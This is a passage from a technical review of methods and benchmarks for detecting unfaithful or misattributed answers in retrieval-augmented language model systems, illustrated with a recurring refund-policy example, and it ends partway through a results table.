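On 408 RAGTruth answers with corrected labels, this method had an F1 of 0.776, compared with 0.727 for a single prompt asking the same model to identify the faulty passages. The gain came from recall, which rose from 0.630 to 0.718.

The method avoids several of Ragas's losses. The judge receives the question when there is one. The rule about contradictions also fixes the weakness of best-chunk scoring, because the sentence that gives Business customers 14 days would override a mistaken match with the sentence about Standard customers. If a chunk seems to contradict a claim only because its heading is missing, the third step lets the judge change its verdict. But the method still splits the answer into sentences, so it would miss a false order that two true sentences suggest together.

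Averaging also lets true but unnecessary claims raise a reply's score even if the deadline is still wrong. Failing an answer for a single bad claim prevents this but produces more false alarms. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of sound claims, independently of each other, it will flag 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, of sound answers with ten claims. A developer could instead report a separate verdict for the claim that answers the question.

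### Judges against trained detectors

In 2024, trained detectors clearly outperformed prompted language models. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on RAGTruth, and it detected faulty responses with an F1 of 78.7%. Prompted GPT-4-turbo reached 63.4%. It flagged 97.9% of the faulty responses, but more than half of the responses it flagged were labeled sound.

The lead had mostly gone by 2026. TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers that three models gave to questions from five existing datasets. The source texts average 9,300 characters, about seven times the average for RAGTruth's questions. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues compared a judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they fine-tuned on each benchmark. These are the F1 scores:

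| Benchmark | Judge | Fine-tuned detector |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, wrong answers written on instruction | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth, questions only | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.694 | 0.663 |

Annotators found 35% of the TRIVIA+ answers unfaithful, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.52. Both detectors score modestly higher. The comparison favours the fine-tuned model because the researchers chose its cutoff to maximise F1 on the test answers. Neither adding three worked examples to the judge's prompt nor rewriting the prompt with an automatic tool improved the judge's score on TRIVIA+.

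The judge was more accurate than the fine-tuned detector on long sources. When the source had fewer than 1,000 characters, the judge had an F1 of 0.712 and the detector 0.725. Above 5,000 characters, the judge scored 0.621 and the detector 0.504. Unfaithful answers were rarer with long sources, which lowers F1 for any detector, but that doesn't explain why the fine-tuned detector's score fell further. A more likely reason is that its training left out the longest 16% of the TRIVIA+ examples.

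FaithJudge, a method from Tamber and colleagues, gives a judge examples of errors that human annotators marked in other summaries of the same article. The examples come from FaithBench, which contains ten models' summaries of each of 75 articles, so the judge reads the other nine when it evaluates one. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best judge without such examples. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with clear errors and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 sound ones.

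Models often make the same mistake about the same text, so part of this gain may come from the judge recognising an error that annotators had already marked in another summary. That would help a company testing several models on a fixed set of questions. If annotators had marked "30 days" as wrong in one model's reply to the Business customer, the judge should be more likely to reject it in another's. But FaithJudge can't check live replies to new questions, for which no annotated examples exist. Tamber and colleagues also point out that a model could avoid errors under their measure by copying the article, since they don't score whether a summary is useful.

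SHAM-Bench makes the broadest comparison, with 6,461 examples from six datasets and six tasks, including summarising, translating and answering questions. Huang and Lane scored each detector on whether it flagged the right sentences. The first column of results averages the six tasks:

| Detector | All six tasks | RAGTruth questions | FaithBench summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.691 | 0.610 | 0.493 |
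| Llama-2, trained on RAGTruth | 0.638 | 0.869 | 0.349 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.638 | 0.842 | 0.363 |
| MiniCheck, 7B | 0.632 | 0.466 | 0.378 |
| AlignScore, large | 0.595 | 0.492 | 0.348 |

The detectors trained on RAGTruth did very well on RAGTruth's own questions but poorly on FaithBench, while the judge was more consistent. Reasoning before the verdict also helped. Without it, GPT-5-mini's average fell to 0.641, and a small Qwen model's fell from 0.631 to 0.504.

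The high scores on RAGTruth questions should be interpreted with care because Huang and Lane average F1 over answers, and a detector apparently gets a full 1 for flagging nothing in a sound answer. The results of Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues imply that only about 18% of RAGTruth's test answers to questions have a fault marked in them. A detector that never flagged anything would therefore score about 0.82, well above GPT-5-mini and only slightly below the two detectors trained on RAGTruth.

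All of these judges are now well behind the best models, so a current judge would probably score higher, though the studies don't show by how much.

### Which errors the judge missed

Huang and Lane also looked for marked errors that GPT-5-mini had missed completely. Of the 10,066 spans that annotators had marked across the benchmark, 7,542 overlapped with something the judge flagged and 2,524 did not. GPT-5.4 sorted the missed spans into five categories:

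| Category | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error, where the mark itself is doubtful | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

Misattribution is the category closest to the wrong-subject error. It includes applying one entity's facts to another, merging separate cases and crediting a claim to the wrong passage. Huang and Lane describe most of the genuine misses as subtle departures from the source, but they make an exception for misattribution, where the judge can miss even a large error.

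Excluding the doubtful labels, misattribution accounts for about a fifth of the misses, or roughly 180 spans. The judge caught some misattributions, but the study doesn't report how many, so a miss rate can't be calculated from these figures. The categories are approximate because no person checked GPT-5.4's sorting.

Counting any overlap as a catch is also lenient. One summary in the benchmark says that a university "has a student body that is 55% undergraduate". The source says that 55% of the university's undergraduates come from Mississippi, so the summary attached a real figure to the wrong fact. The judge flagged everything the annotators had marked in this summary, but two-thirds of the text it flagged was text they had not marked, so a user would know that something was wrong but not exactly what.

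### How few of the test errors come from the source

A benchmark that contains few source-built errors can give a high score to a detector that misses them. Niu and colleagues report that baseless content was much more common than conflicts in RAGTruth, especially in answers to questions. Conflicts made up only 7.5% of the faulty characters in the test answers to questions, as the experiment on recovering hidden words showed. If a detector caught all of the conflicts instead of a fifth of them, its overall recall on those answers would rise by only six percentage points.

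RAGTruth differs from the refund case in other ways too. About 65% of its 14,289 faulty spans come from turning business records into prose, where a typical mistake is to read an empty field as "no". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only 7% of them. The rest came from Llama-2 and Mistral models from 2023, which made many more mistakes and perhaps different ones.

TRIVIA+ has a very different mix of errors. Its judge caught 83.2% of the answers with a contradiction, 74.1% of those with only unmentioned content and 82.1% of all unfaithful answers, which implies that about 88% of the unfaithful test answers contained a contradiction. Around 60% of the unfaithful answers in the full set came from DROP, whose questions require counting or comparing facts in a passage. A model that fails at this can easily return a number from the wrong part of the passage, so TRIVIA+ probably contains many errors built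 from source material, though no label identifies them.

The way the researchers chose questions may also have removed some of these errors. To find likely mistakes efficiently, they kept only questions for which the largest model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer (a similarity score below 0.1). "Business customers have 30 days" shares four of its five words with "Business customers have 14 days", so the filter would have dropped it. The researchers acknowledge this risk. They found that detectors did about equally well on answers with similarity below 0.01 and between 0.01 and 0.1, but that comparison doesn't cover answers above 0.1.

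More detailed labels would help. Belikova and Rykov point out that a simple faulty-or-sound label doesn't distinguish swapping two entities from adding an unsupported detail. Of the benchmarks they list with more detailed labels, FRANK, a set of annotated summaries, comes closest to what is needed here. It labels content from outside the article separately from errors in entities, circumstances, pronouns and links between sentences. But its summaries don't answer a user's question. FELM and DiaHalu, which cover models' answers and conversations, do have labels for irrelevance.

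### Labels that miss errors

The labels themselves are incomplete. For RAGTruth++, two annotators independently reviewed 408 RAGTruth answers and summaries. Yu and colleagues report that the number of spans marked as hallucinated rose from 86 to 865, or from about one per five texts to about two per text.

Missing labels distort precision and recall in opposite directions. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 errors, but the annotators marked only the ten most obvious. A detector flags 50 spans. Of these, 45 are real errors, including nine of the ten marked ones:

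| | Using the incomplete labels | Using all the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 9/50 = 18% | 45/50 = 90% |
| Recall | 9/10 = 90% | 45/100 = 45% |

When annotators overlook errors, a benchmark understates a detector's precision because it counts correct detections of those errors as false alarms. It also overstates recall because it includes only the errors that people noticed easily. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4-turbo's precision on RAGTruth spans was 18.4%, but some of its false alarms may have been real errors.

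Training on incomplete labels makes the problem worse, since a detector learns to ignore the errors the annotators ignored. LettuceDetect was trained on the original RAGTruth labels. Scored against the new labels, it caught only 23% of the faulty texts, although 92% of those it flagged were faulty. HHEM caught 27%, with no false alarms. High precision is easier to reach when more of the texts count as faulty, so the low recall is more informative.

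A tenfold increase probably reflects stricter standards as well as missed errors. Yu and colleagues relabelled a larger set of 2,675 RAGTruth responses themselves and found 3.1 times as many faulty spans as before. About 39% of the new spans were unsupported generalisations, and 18% were inferences stated as fact, which careful annotators can disagree about. Another 25% were errors of number or logic, including some clear errors built from source material. In one, the source reported that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and five crew, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew".

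Their method may also favour detectors like their own. A language model flagged responses where it disagreed with the original labels, and two of the researchers reviewed those 1,546 cases. They checked only 70 of the others and found more than 98% correctly labelled. An error that both the original annotators and the language model missed would usually stay unmarked, and language-model judges may be likely to miss it too.

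Annotators also mark some sound text as wrong. Among the misses in SHAM-Bench, GPT-5.4 found doubtful labels amounting to about 16% of all marked spans. Replacing the annotators with a language model doesn't solve this. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues gave their judge worked examples, and its F1 was 0.929 against labels from a commercial model but 0.692 against human labels. A benchmark with machine-made labels can therefore make a judge look far better than it is.

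### What synthetic errors can test

Researchers can avoid some labelling problems by making the errors themselves. If they replace "14" with "30" in a correct answer, they already know where the error is and where the number came from. They can also make as many examples of a rare error as the test requires. Synthetic errors are therefore good for testing whether a detector catches one particular mistake when everything else stays the same.

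Errors written on purpose can't show how often models make such mistakes on their own, and they may be easier to detect than natural ones. In HaluEval, GPT-3.5 was told to write wrong answers. The fine-tuned detector scored an F1 of 0.996 there but less than 0.7 on the two benchmarks with natural errors, which suggests that it learned to recognise how GPT-3.5 writes when told to be wrong. The earlier tests of probes that saw only the answer also suggest this.

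A model told to write a wrong answer may also fail to do so, and the supposedly sound answers may contain natural errors, as Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues warn. Editing a single number avoids the first problem but creates an unusually isolated mistake. A model that really confuses the two kinds of customer might describe the Standard refund procedure throughout its reply, which would give a detector more errors to find.

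Belikova and Rykov describe a middle course, in which researchers create conditions that make errors likely and let the model produce them. The PsiloQA dataset does this by withholding the text that a model needs to answer, which mostly encourages models to invent facts. To get errors built from source material, researchers would do better to supply passages about several similar subjects and ask about one of them.

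### A test with matched questions

An adequate test would pair the same passage and reply with two different questions, one that the reply answers correctly and one that it answers incorrectly. For example, the reply "30 days" would appear once for a Standard customer and once for a Business customer. A detector that ignores the question has an AUC of 0.5 on such pairs, as the earlier proof showed.

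Using each passage in two versions closes another loophole. In the second version, the researcher exchanges the two periods, so that Standard customers have 14 days and Business customers have 30. Two passages, two questions and two replies give eight items:

| Passage | Who asks | "30 days" | "14 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard customer | Right | Wrong |
| Original | Business customer | Wrong | Right |
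| Exchanged | Standard customer | Wrong | Right |
| Exchanged | Business customer | Right | Wrong |

Every pair of inputs drawn from the passage, question and reply appears once in an example where the reply is right and once in an example where it is wrong. A detector that reads only the question and reply, relying on its memory of typical refund terms, would therefore have an AUC of 0.5. So would one that reads only the reply and relies on its style. A detector must use all three inputs together to do better.

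Scoring whole pairs would make failures easier to see. The detector would get a point only if it accepted the right item and rejected the wrong one. Random guessing would score 25%, and a detector that gives the same verdict whatever the question would score zero, even though its ordinary accuracy is 50%.

The test should also include full sentences, with separate labels for support and correctness. The original passage supports "Standard customers have 30 days" whoever asks, but the reply is correct only for the Standard customer. A single label would mark the reply as sound for both customers or faulty for both. Correct paraphrases such as "two weeks" would show whether a detector just rewards copied words, and invented numbers such as "45 days" would show how much harder copied errors are to detect.

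Some of the wrong replies should be ones that models produce naturally. Researchers could give several current models passages about similar subjects, collect the wrong answers that come from the passages, and write a second question for each answer that makes it correct. This keeps the model's own wording and still produces a matched pair. Annotators would need to see the question and check both labels, because a passage can turn out to be ambiguous. All items made from one passage should stay in either the training set or the test set, so that a detector can't learn the answer from a near copy.

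Such a test doesn't need to be very large. With 400 independent pairs, a detector's score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Comparing results for adjacent sentences and separate documents, or for dates and customer types, would take a few hundred pairs of each kind. TRIVIA+, FaithBench and SHAM-Bench all reuse sources, but none pairs one reply with two questions in this way.

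## Locating the error and tracing its source

A judge may reject an answer without showing which words are wrong or where they came from. Span-level detectors mark the faulty words, and attribution methods link parts of the answer to source passages. Both can save a lot of rereading, but an attribution method can trace a wrong answer to the exact sentence it came from without indicating that the answer is wrong.

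### Influence, support and the right answer

Readers often expect one citation to settle three questions. Which passage influenced these words? Which passage supports them? Does that passage answer what the user asked? When a Business customer asks about the refund period, the answers can differ:

| Reply | Sentence that influenced the number | Sentence that supports the reply | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
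| "Business customers have 14 days" | Business | Business | Yes |
| "Business customers have 30 days" | Standard | None | No |
| "Standard customers have 30 days" | Standard | Standard | No |
| "Business customers have 14 days", from a model that already knew the policy | Possibly none | Business | Yes |

In the second row, the sentence that produced the number doesn't support the reply, so a system that checked both influence and support could flag the error. In the third row, the sentence that produced the number also supports the reply, so the error can be found only by checking the reply against the user's question.

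*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "contributive attribution", which finds the sources that caused a statement, from "corroborative attribution", which finds the sources that support it. The paper points out that if a model misreads a fact, a corroborative method may find nothing, while a contributive method should find the misread fact.

### Deleting sentences to measure influence

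ContextCite deletes parts of the context and measures how the probability of the original answer changes:

1. It splits the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. It makes many random versions of the context, each with some of the sentences deleted. These deletions are called ablations.
3. For each version, it calculates p, the probability that the model would give the same answer.
4. It fits a simple model, called a surrogate, that predicts p from which sentences remain.
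5. It uses the surrogate's weights as the sentences' scores.

The surrogate is linear:

log[p/(1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d,

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i remains and 0 if not. The logarithm is there because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while a linear prediction can take any value. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most of the weights to zero. As *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains, this works because a model often relies on only a few sources, so the surrogate can need fewer ablations than there are sources. In one of ContextCite's examples, 32 ablations were enough for 98 sentences.

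Suppose a model has told the Business customer "30 days". With invented probabilities, and ignoring the sentence about annual subscribers, the ablations might give:

| Standard sentence | Business sentence | Probability of "30 days" | log[p/(1 − p)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Kept | Deleted | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Deleted | Kept | 0.013 | −4.33 |
| Deleted | Deleted | 0.10 | −2.20 |

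Keeping the Standard sentence raises the last column by about 5.1, and keeping the Business sentence lowers it by about 2.1, so their weights are about 5.1 and -2.1. The method has correctly traced the error to the Standard sentence. But if the model had correctly answered "14 days", the Business sentence would have the large positive weight and the Standard sentence might have a negative one. The weights show that the two sentences had opposite effects on the answer, but not which sentence the model should have used.

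ContextCite is good at finding which sentences in the context influence an answer. On three datasets and with two models, deleting the sentences it ranked highest lowered the answer's probability at least as much as deleting those chosen by attention, gradients, text similarity or one-at-a-time deletion. Bouke's sensitivity detector also removed chunks of context, but to find unsupported sentences rather than sources.

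Cohen-Wang and colleagues then combined influence with support by giving the model only the most influential sentences and asking it whether its answer was correct. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, this separated right answers from wrong ones better than giving the model the whole context. It could also help with the refund error, because a model that sees only the Standard sentence has little reason to accept a claim about Business customers. But the model would still accept "Standard customers have 30 days" unless the prompt also asked whether that answered the question.

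The same researchers had the model answer again using only the top-ranked sentences, which improved accuracy on average. For a wrong-span error, this could make things worse. The sentence about Business customers has a negative weight, so pruning would remove it and keep the sentence the model misused.

A low influence score is ambiguous because deleting a sentence barely changes the answer if the model already learned the fact in training, a problem Bouke's detector shares. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared the rankings from four attribution methods before and after fine-tuning a model. For a Llama model, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the methods reliably distinguished information in the context from information learned in training.

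Private facts, such as a small company's refund terms, largely avoid this problem because the model is unlikely to have learned them. But a copied "30 days" should then get a strong, accurate trace, and a user who takes a strong trace as a sign of reliability will trust the wrong number.

### Tracing with attention

Tracing words to their sources with attention weights takes less extra computation, since the model computes the weights anyway. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) average each generated word's attention across all layers and heads. They then add up the attention to each source sentence and assign the word to the sentence with the largest total. That total is also the word's "groundedness" score.

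Unlike the lookback ratio, this shows where in the context the attention went. On summaries of radiology reports, the traced sentences matched the correct sources with an F1 above 92%. But the groundedness score doesn't include that location. A wrong "30" with half of its attention on the sentence about Standard customers scores 0.5, and so does a correct "14" with half of its attention on the sentence about Business customers.

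The score's AUC for detecting errors was 0.77 with a medical model and 0.59 with a general one. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of the medical model's output raised the faithful share of the rest from 61.7% to 72.6%. It follows that only about 18% of the withheld text was faithful, so the score does find unfaithful sentences. It probably works best on invented statements, for which no source sentence attracts much attention.

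### Citations that the model writes itself

Many RAG systems have the model write its own citations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how a model decides when to cite. They ran a small Llama model twice on each question, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and checked whether the model became more or less likely to open a citation bracket.

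The citation decision relied heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document, and the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a citation can come from a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer. They could also control this process. When they amplified the components they had identified, a 20% increase restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers.

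A rule based on matching names would not prevent a wrong-span error. The refund page mentions Business customers, so the rule would lead the model to cite it after "30 days" just as it would after "14 days". The experiments used one model and mostly short documents containing a single fact, and current models may cite more accurately.

Asking a model to explain itself is not much better. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B had to name the document whose removal would most change its decision. Removing the documents confirmed its choice on only 26% of 200 questions.

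Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, measured citations and answers separately on 7,405 questions that each needed evidence from more than one document. The citations of a small Qwen model had an average F1 of 71.6% against the documents known to contain the evidence, but only 53.5% of its answers were correct. Even if every correct answer had perfect citations, the wrong answers must have had an average citation score of at least

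(0.7155 − 0.5353) / (1 − 0.5353) ≈ 0.39.

The model often cited at least some of the right documents for answers marked wrong. However, the marking compared strings of text, so some of these answers may have been correct but worded differently.

They also describe an answer that seven uncited documents influenced. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they usually set the cutoff for influence at the median score for each question, which labels about half the documents influential whatever the model did.

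### What a reader can do with a trace

A trace may let a person see an error that the trace alone can't detect. If the interface displays "Standard customers have 30 days to request a refund" beside the reply "30 days", a Business customer can tell that the sentence doesn't apply to them. A link to the whole page is less useful because the reader has to find the relevant line and may stop at the first "30 days".

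The displayed text has to name its subject, even if that means adding a heading from further up the page. Otherwise the trace will seem to confirm the mistake.

Tracing would also make some recombination errors easier to notice. The sentence that gives Business customers 14 days and a 10% restocking fee traces to two pages, so a reader might ask whether both pages refer to the same customers. An entity check could test this automatically. Events placed in the wrong order are harder to notice because each event traces to a sentence that supports it, and an omission leaves no words to trace.

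It is unclear how often readers would catch these errors, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their traces on a model checking its own answers, not on people. Van Dort and Heuss cite research in which even misleading explanations increased users' trust, so citations may also make readers less careful.

### Marking the faulty words

Span-level detectors mark the parts of an answer that the context doesn't support. The simplest design, used by LettuceDetect, is token labelling. A small language model reads the context, question and answer together and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. The detector then joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into spans.

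A generative detector writes out the faulty phrases, and a program then finds them in the answer. Reasoning-trained detectors are generative models that work through the evidence before listing the phrases. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, trained one by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose as its phrases more closely matched the ones annotators had marked.

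The usual measure of that match is span-F1. If G is the set of characters that the annotators marked and P is the set that the detector marked, precision is |P ∩ G| / |P|, recall is |P ∩ G| / |G|, and

span-F1 = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|).

Suppose the answer is "Business customers have 30 days" and an annotator marks "30 days", which is seven characters including the space:

| The detector marks | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
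|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| "have 30 days" | 58% | 100% | 0.74 |
| "30" | 100% | 29% | 0.44 |
| The whole answer | 23% | 100% | 0.37 |
| "Business customers" | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Each of the first four marks would show a reader where the mistake is, yet their scores range from 0.37 to 1. The last mark scores zero, although changing "Business" to "Standard" would make the sentence true.

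When researchers pool characters over a whole test set, long errors also count for more than short ones. If the only errors are an invented sentence of 100 characters and a wrong two-digit number, a detector that marks only the sentence has a recall of 100/102 and a span-F1 of 0.99. A detector can therefore score high while missing every wrong number copied from the source.

When Su and colleagues used span-F1 as a training reward, their detector learned to mark too little. It earned the full reward on a sound answer by marking nothing, but on a faulty answer it had to find the exact words in error. Halving the training signal from sound answers raised their 7-billion-parameter model's average recall from 47.3% to 51.2%.

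Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, gave the detector more guidance during training. When it made a mistake, a teacher model analysed its reasoning and asked a leading question without revealing the answer. These are their span-F1 scores on RAGTruth, out of 100:

| Detector | Answers to questions | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 4B | 63.9 | 63.3 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 64.4 | 58.9 |
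| Su and colleagues, 14B | 54.8 | 58.3 |
| o3, prompted | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 44.4 | 42.9 |

Training clearly helped, but the simple token labeller still scored slightly higher on answers to questions. GPT-5 found 71% of the faulty characters, but RAGTruth's annotators had marked only 31% of the characters it flagged. The annotators missed many errors, so some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms may have been real errors.

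### Beyond ordinary documents

*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that extended the task to computer code, the output of developer tools, and structured documents. A language model proposed small replacements in correct answers, and a program then made each replacement, so the exact position of every error was known. The benchmark has 74,285 new examples, plus material from RAGTruth and PsiloQA.

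They trained both a generative detector with 2 billion parameters and a token labeller on this material, with these span-F1 scores:

| Test material | Generative detector | Token labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.689 | 0.642 |
| Code | 0.602 | 0.508 |
| Tool output | 0.719 | 0.588 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.817 | 0.708 |
| RAGTruth | 0.574 | 0.528 |

On code, the older LettuceDetect-large scored 0.17 and the best prompted judge 0.22. The judges often flagged correct new code because it wasn't in the repository. LettuceDetect-large had trained on ordinary text, and the new token labeller did much better, so most of the gap comes from the training material rather than the choice between labelling tokens and generating phrases.

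The benchmark tests some errors built from source material but excludes others. Kovács and colleagues discarded an edit if the name it introduced already occurred in the evidence, so a "fabricated reference" is never a real name taken from the wrong place. The detector's prompt also states that text consistent with the context is not an error, so "Standard customers have 30 days" would be acceptable as an answer to a Business customer. However, the hardest remaining cases in code include field names that exist in the repository but are used in the wrong place. These are close to wrong-span errors, but Kovács and colleagues do not score them separately.

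Results on PsiloQA are less informative about copied errors, because its questions mostly lead models to invent facts. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) tested span detection on PsiloQA's English examples in *SIRIN*, a toolkit for comparing detectors. A 4-billion-parameter judge had an F1 of 0 before training and 74.8 after. The best probe scored 73.2, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 72.4 without training.

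These scores are less impressive than they look. The untrained model ranked characters no better than chance, so its average precision of 51.3% should equal the share of faulty characters. At that share, a detector that marked every character as faulty would have an F1 of about 68.

### Errors with no obvious span

A wrong link between two correct words is hard to annotate. Kaman (2026), in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion*, gives the example "The fire was extinguished by the crew". If someone else put the fire out, the sentence is false, even if the source mentions the fire, the crew and the extinguishing. An annotator could mark "the crew", the verb or the whole sentence, and a detector that marked a different span would score lower. SHAM-Bench avoids some of this problem by scoring whole sentences, though a sentence can contain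 several claims.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses written descriptions of errors instead of marked spans. In one example, the source gives Neil Armstrong's age as 38 and Buzz Aldrin's as 39, but the summary says both were 39. A description can state this discrepancy, while a mark on "both" or "39" would leave the reader to guess what was wrong. For the refund error, a description could say that the 30 days apply to Standard customers.

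The benchmark contains 1,405 summaries. Another language model decides whether a detector's descriptions match the annotators'. Human checks put the precision of its matches at 0.95 and the recall at 0.92. The best of the four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.67. The models averaged an F1 of 0.60 when they read the whole summary and reasoned step by step, and 0.55 with a method that first split the summary into atomic facts. All four models date from 2024, so current ones may do considerably better.

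The researchers' categories of errors that models had missed included correct facts "being combined poorly". In their example, the source describes a groundbreaking mission to learn about the solar system, but the summary mentions groundbreaking research. The most common misses, however, were true details that the source didn't contain. When people replaced such details with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the replacements, so the models seem to have relied on their own knowledge instead of the source. A copied refund period is the opposite case, because the model has the source's words but no knowledge of its own about the period.

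The models also often reported details missing from the summary as errors, although the prompt limited them to checking the summary's claims. These reports count as mistakes in a faithfulness test, but they could be useful in a checker for misleading omissions.

*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, has a label for "False Concatenation" alongside labels for wrong names, numbers and dates, but detectors must still mark spans. Models that were only prompted did poorly, especially at matching exact span boundaries, and fine-tuned models did much better.

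### Scoring links instead of words

Kaman's detector, published in November 2026, scores connections between words. It reduces an answer to its main words and links any two that are within three grammatical steps of each other in the same sentence. "Business customers have 30 days" would give links such as business–customer and customer–day.

The detector then collects evidence for and against each link from three places. It measures how confidently the model wrote the linked words in the original answer and in ten resampled answers. An NLI model checks the sentence against the source, and SelfCheckGPT checks the sentence against the resamples. If r is the total evidence for a link and s the total against it, the risk works out as

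risk = (s + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A "neutral" label from the NLI model adds nothing to r or s, so the score depends on the other evidence. This is the main idea behind the "Z-number" in the study's title, which is a value paired with a measure of its reliability.

Suppose the model makes the same refund error in all eleven answers. With invented inputs, the evidence on the link between "customer" and "day" might be:

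| Evidence | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| NLI model, comparing the sentence with the passage | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Agreement with the resampled answers | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 20.9 | 9.1 |

The NLI evidence alone would give a risk of 9/11, or 0.82. Using all the evidence lowers the risk to 10.1/32, or 0.32, because the detector counts the model's repeated mistake as support. A well-supported link might score about 0.07, so the detector could still rank the error as more suspect, but by a much smaller margin. If the model had answered "14 days" in half of the resamples, the resamples would have strengthened the warning.

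Kaman tested the method on 1,350 RAGTruth answers with 201,782 links, of which 7.4% counted as faulty. Its average AUC was 0.793, compared with 0.767 for entailment alone and 0.725 for SelfCheckGPT. A plain average of the same three risks reached 0.787, so the method's own way of combining them improved the ranking only slightly. Checking the 10% of links ranked riskiest would find 41% of the faulty ones, compared with 37% using entailment alone.

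The gain was largest on prose written from structured records, where the method's AUC was 0.074 to 0.096 higher than entailment's. On answers to questions, it was 0.015 to 0.030 lower. Kaman attributes this to entailment working well on short passages. Repeated misreadings, as in the refund example, could also be a reason, but the study did not test this.

Scoring by link makes the results look like stronger evidence about wrong links than they are. Kaman's labels come from RAGTruth's marked spans, and a link counts as faulty if either of its words is inside one, even if the link itself is correct. Kaman also writes that RAGTruth's errors are mostly wrong combinations of right words, but the dataset's labels can't confirm this.

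The detector also doesn't check each link against the source separately. The NLI model evaluates the sentence as a whole, so every link in it receives the same verdict. SelfCheckGPT also gives each sentence a single score. If a sentence contains a correct link and a wrong one, usually only the confidence of the model that wrote the answer can distinguish them, and a model that misread the passage may be equally confident in both.

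For a wrong-span error, the detector can flag "Business customers have 30 days", but in a bare "30 days" the only link it can score is between the number and its unit. For recombination errors, it can point to the doubtful pair of words when both are in one sentence. There are no links between sentences, so it has nothing to score when an answer puts two events in the wrong order or gives one man's birth and another man's death in separate sentences.

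## How common these errors are and what a high score is worth

A test of a detector measures how often it catches errors that researchers have already found or created. Someone who runs a RAG system also needs to know how often the system makes each kind of error, because missing most wrong-span errors does little harm if they are rare. Counting these errors requires comparing the system's answers with reference answers known to be correct.

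### Counting errors against a reference answer

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, tested every claim in an answer twice, once against the reference answer and once against the retrieved chunks. A language model extracted the claims and judged whether each text entailed them. This sorts the claims into four groups:

| | A retrieved chunk entails the claim | No retrieved chunk does |
|---|---|---|
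| The reference answer entails it | Correct and faithful | Self-knowledge |
| The reference answer does not | Noise sensitivity | Hallucination |

Noise sensitivity is the share of an answer's claims that are in the retrieved text but not in the reference answer. Ru and colleagues split it by where the claim came from. They call a chunk relevant if it entails at least one claim in the reference answer. If M is the set of claims in the system's answer and G is the reference answer,

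relevant noise sensitivity = |{c in M : G ⊭ c and a relevant chunk ⊨ c}| / |M|.

Irrelevant noise sensitivity uses the same formula, but with an irrelevant chunk in place of a relevant one. Faithfulness is the share of claims in the left column of the table, so it counts every noise claim as a success.

Suppose the reference answer for the Business customer is "Business customers have 14 days" and the system's reply makes four claims:

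| Claim in the reply | Group |
|---|---|
| "Business customers have 14 days" | Correct and faithful |
| "Standard customers have 30 days" | Relevant noise |
| "Annual subscribers have 60 days" | Relevant noise |
| "You must return the original packaging" | Hallucination |

The reply's faithfulness is 3/4 and its relevant noise sensitivity is 1/2. Its precision, the share of its claims that the reference answer entails, is only 1/4. But the two noise claims are true and harmless alongside the right deadline. Noise sensitivity overstates the number of real errors because it treats every claim outside the reference answer as incorrect.

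Sorting wrong claims into hallucination and noise can also miss errors built from source material. The passage contradicts "Business customers have 30 days", so a perfect checker would count that claim as hallucination, along with "45 days". A checker misled by the shared words would count it as noise. To count wrong-subject errors, an evaluator has to read the claims in both groups.

### Eight systems in 2024

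Ru and colleagues combined two search methods with four language models and tested the eight resulting systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields, including finance, biomedicine and novels. Each system retrieved 20 chunks per question. These are the averages for four of the systems:

| Model and search method | Faithfulness | Precision | Relevant noise | Irrelevant noise | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
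| GPT-4, matching words | 87.9% | 61.0% | 26.2% | 4.1% | 8.7% |
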